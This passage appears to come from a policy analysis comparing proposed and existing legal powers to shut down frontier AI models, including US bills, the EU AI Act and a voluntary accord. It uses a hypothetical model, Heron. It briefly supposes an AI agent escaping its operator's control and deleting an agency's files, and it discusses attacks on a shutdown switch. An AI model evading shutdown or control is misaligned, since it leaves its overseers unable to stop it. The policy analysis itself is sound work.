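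The duty to maintain a switch is harder to apply. Read strictly, it could require Larkfield to be able to stop every copy of its model, including those on closed networks that it can't reach. The department would be unlikely to accept a new connection from Larkfield into its classified systems. DHS should make the contractor responsible for a switch inside the network and send inspectors with the right clearances to test it. The bill leaves these details to the rules.

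On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk (2026), a site that tracks legislation, listed at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to chair their caucus, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't, he will have to introduce it again. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also wants developers to maintain a kill switch.

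### The federal framework draft

A second proposal began with audits and included no emergency shutdown power. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, large frontier developers would publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Licensed outside organisations would audit them every six months.

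Under the draft, an auditor that concludes a model it previously approved is no longer safe enough has seven days to report this to the government. The developer must respond within another seven days, and within 21 days of that report must tell the auditor what it has done to fix the problem. The auditor can recommend corrections but can't make the developer shut the model down, and the model can stay in service throughout.

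Under section 111, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, or an injunction requiring compliance. An injunction might lead indirectly to a shutdown. If Larkfield's published framework promised to withdraw Heron when no adequate safeguard existed, a judge could order Larkfield to do so. As with SB 53, this would give developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

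The draft is more lenient toward government use than the Kill Switch Act is. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks "from lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the Pentagon lawfully used Heron to select targets, the auditors could disregard the risks of that use. It is less clear whether they could disregard a hidden fault that made Heron select the wrong targets.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. This version adds an emergency power which, according to BillTrack50, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the threshold as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage. Commerce could therefore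 act on Larkfield's test results before anyone was hurt, which DHS could not do. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, two departments could issue orders about the same model and disagree about when to lift them.

The FRONTIER Act's future was uncertain in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Trahan's party will control both chambers of Congress from January.

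Other Democrats want to go much further. A bill introduced in September to ban artificial superintelligence would halt advanced training and block new releases until a new federal department had staff and rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Even this pause does not seem to apply to models already in service.

### Proposals for time to repair

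Maldonado would put more steps before a shutdown. The government would tell the developer about the fault in confidence and set a deadline for repairing the safeguards. If the repair failed, officials could restrict the dangerous ability or limit who may use the model. They would order a full shutdown only as a last resort, but could skip the early steps if there were a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

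She would also require the government to show that open or foreign models don't already have the ability it wants to suppress. This test works well for a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 but badly for a model that escapes its operator's control. If a Heron agent is deleting an agency's files, the agency needs to stop it whether or not a Chinese model could do the same.

Neither her proposal nor the Kill Switch Act would work very well in a fast-moving emergency. A repair period could leave a dangerous model running, and an order without an end date could keep a safe model off. Congress could instead let an official order an immediate stop with written reasons, and have the order lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. If the official was wrong, the company would lose three days of service.

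A government can also require a kill switch as a condition of buying a model. On 23 September, Oregon's governor ordered work on procurement safeguards that includes considering a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk. Oregon doesn't need Congress to act, because it can refuse to buy a model that lacks a switch. But a contract would normally let the state stop only its own use of the model.

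### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine these providers took effect only in August 2026.

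The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same meanings would make sense for models. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while a recall aims to get back or disable systems that customers already have. If the Commission had Heron withdrawn, copies already on customers' servers could keep running. A recall would oblige Larkfield to try to disable those copies.

The Commission would normally begin by asking for documents. If they weren't enough, it could evaluate the model through its ordinary interface or source code. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by warning the Commission about a model. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

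The company usually gets at least 10 working days to comment before a decision. In an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. The company then has about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets stricter conditions for asking a company to reduce a systemic risk than for asking it to withdraw the model. A request to reduce the risk must follow an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern", while the article requires only that a request to withdraw the model be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still demand strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

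The Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A special version of Heron for the French army would therefore be exempt. A French benefits office's use of Heron would not be exempt, nor would a defence ministry's use of the ordinary commercial service.

The Commission has no authority over copies of a model that an American agency runs in the United States. But a developer might withdraw the model worldwide if it couldn't separate its European users from the rest, much as Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans in June.

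### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

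A company's internal controls can shut down any system it has access to, if its managers set them up to do so. An auditor can report that the controls don't work, but can't turn a model off. A board committee could order a shutdown if the full board had delegated that power to it, as Delaware law allows. The accord may encourage boards to delegate this power, but it can't delegate it for them.

Its six signatories also do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Palantir, which are among the companies that would have to carry out a stop.

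On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton can question the companies, publicise their failures and advise the President to act. But he would need a statute to order a private company to shut down a model, because neither a voluntary accord nor a presidential appointment can give him that power.

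In his other job as director of national intelligence, Clayton can order intelligence agencies to remove a risky product from their systems under the 2018 supply chain law. He could use this power to remove a model from an intelligence network without the developer's help, but the public would keep using it. The Kill Switch Act would give the director only a right to be consulted.

### The schemes compared

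| Scheme | Who could order a stop | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal | Government copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, at the state attorney general's request | A violation, such as offering a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | At the court's pace | Higher courts | Developer's duties yield to conflicting federal contracts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred outside testing | At once | DHS within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | No exemption, but an agency's own copy is probably out of reach |
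| Great American AI Act (draft) | A court, at the Attorney General's request | A violation, including breach of the developer's own framework | At the court's pace | Higher courts | Risks from lawful federal activity don't count |
| Maldonado's proposal | The government | A dangerous ability that other models lack | After a failed repair, or sooner in a catastrophe | Yes, on a fixed timetable | Works fully only where the vendor hosts the model |
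| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Usually after at least 10 working days | EU courts, within about two months | Excludes exclusively military and national security systems |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company | Whatever the company requires | The company decides | None | Only copies the company can reach |

The Kill Switch Act would be the quickest of these, and Article 93 gives a company the best chance to answer before it has to act. None would reliably let an outsider stop a military's own copy of a model against that military's wishes, so a defence department must decide for itself when a model has become too dangerous to use. The department would call this lack of outside control a strength, since it doesn't want a civilian regulator removing its software during a war.

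### Could someone abuse or attack the switch?

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants the companies that own the models, rather than any government, to control any kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display rogue behavior* (2026). The Kill Switch Act partly meets his objection, because DHS could order companies to use the controls but could not operate them itself. An executive who thought an order was unlawful could refuse it and fight it in court, but would risk a large fine.

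The power could still be abused. A federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and a future administration could do the same to another company by calling a minor fault a loss of control. The officials the Secretary must consult all serve the President, and DHS would review its own orders first. Review by the D.C. Circuit is a better protection, but a developer could be badly damaged if it lost its main product for even a few days.

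Supporters can reply that officials already have less suitable powers, as the June directive showed, and that a statute with defined triggers would restrain them. This is less convincing because the Kill Switch Act leaves the old powers in place. An administration that couldn't prove an incident to DHS's standard could still try another export letter. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to order a safety shutdown of a commercial model.

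A switch also gives attackers a target. Someone who stole the right credentials could cut off hospitals and agencies at once, and someone who convincingly impersonated a DHS official might not need to steal anything. Larkfield should require two employees to approve a full shutdown and should call DHS back on a known number before obeying an emergency order, precautions that would take minutes.

For hosted models, the extra danger is modest because engineers can already unload them. It would be much greater for isolated copies if a law required a remote switch, because a connection that lets Larkfield turn off Heron might also let in a foreign intelligence service. A local switch avoids this, but the people who control it may not want to use it.

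Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports human-controlled emergency switches. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, told Politico that a switch is "not enough" and that the industry should focus on continuous automated monitoring. Both are right, because a switch is useless if nobody notices the problem. Monitoring can also fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September.

### The problem of open weights

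None of these schemes can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. The Kill Switch Act directs DHS to consider how a company makes its weights available, but its definition of a covered company depends on hosted services and similar mechanisms, so publishing weights for anyone to download probably doesn't count. A cloud firm that earned $500 million from hosting an open model would have to be able to stop it, while a small firm running the same model would not.

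A shutdown law could make this worse. If customers thought Washington might suddenly cut off Heron, some would switch to an open model that nobody could cut off, possibly one with fewer safeguards. Maldonado's test would reduce that risk in jailbreak cases by requiring officials to compare the alternatives first. Short orders and ample notice would also help, because customers can plan for a three-day interruption more easily than for one that may never end.

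A shutdown mechanism can still be useful even if it can't stop every model. The hosted versions of Claude and GPT serve many people, and stopping a faulty one would protect most of its users even if open models kept running. For open-weight models, SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have been more useful than its shutdown duty, because the ban applied before publication.
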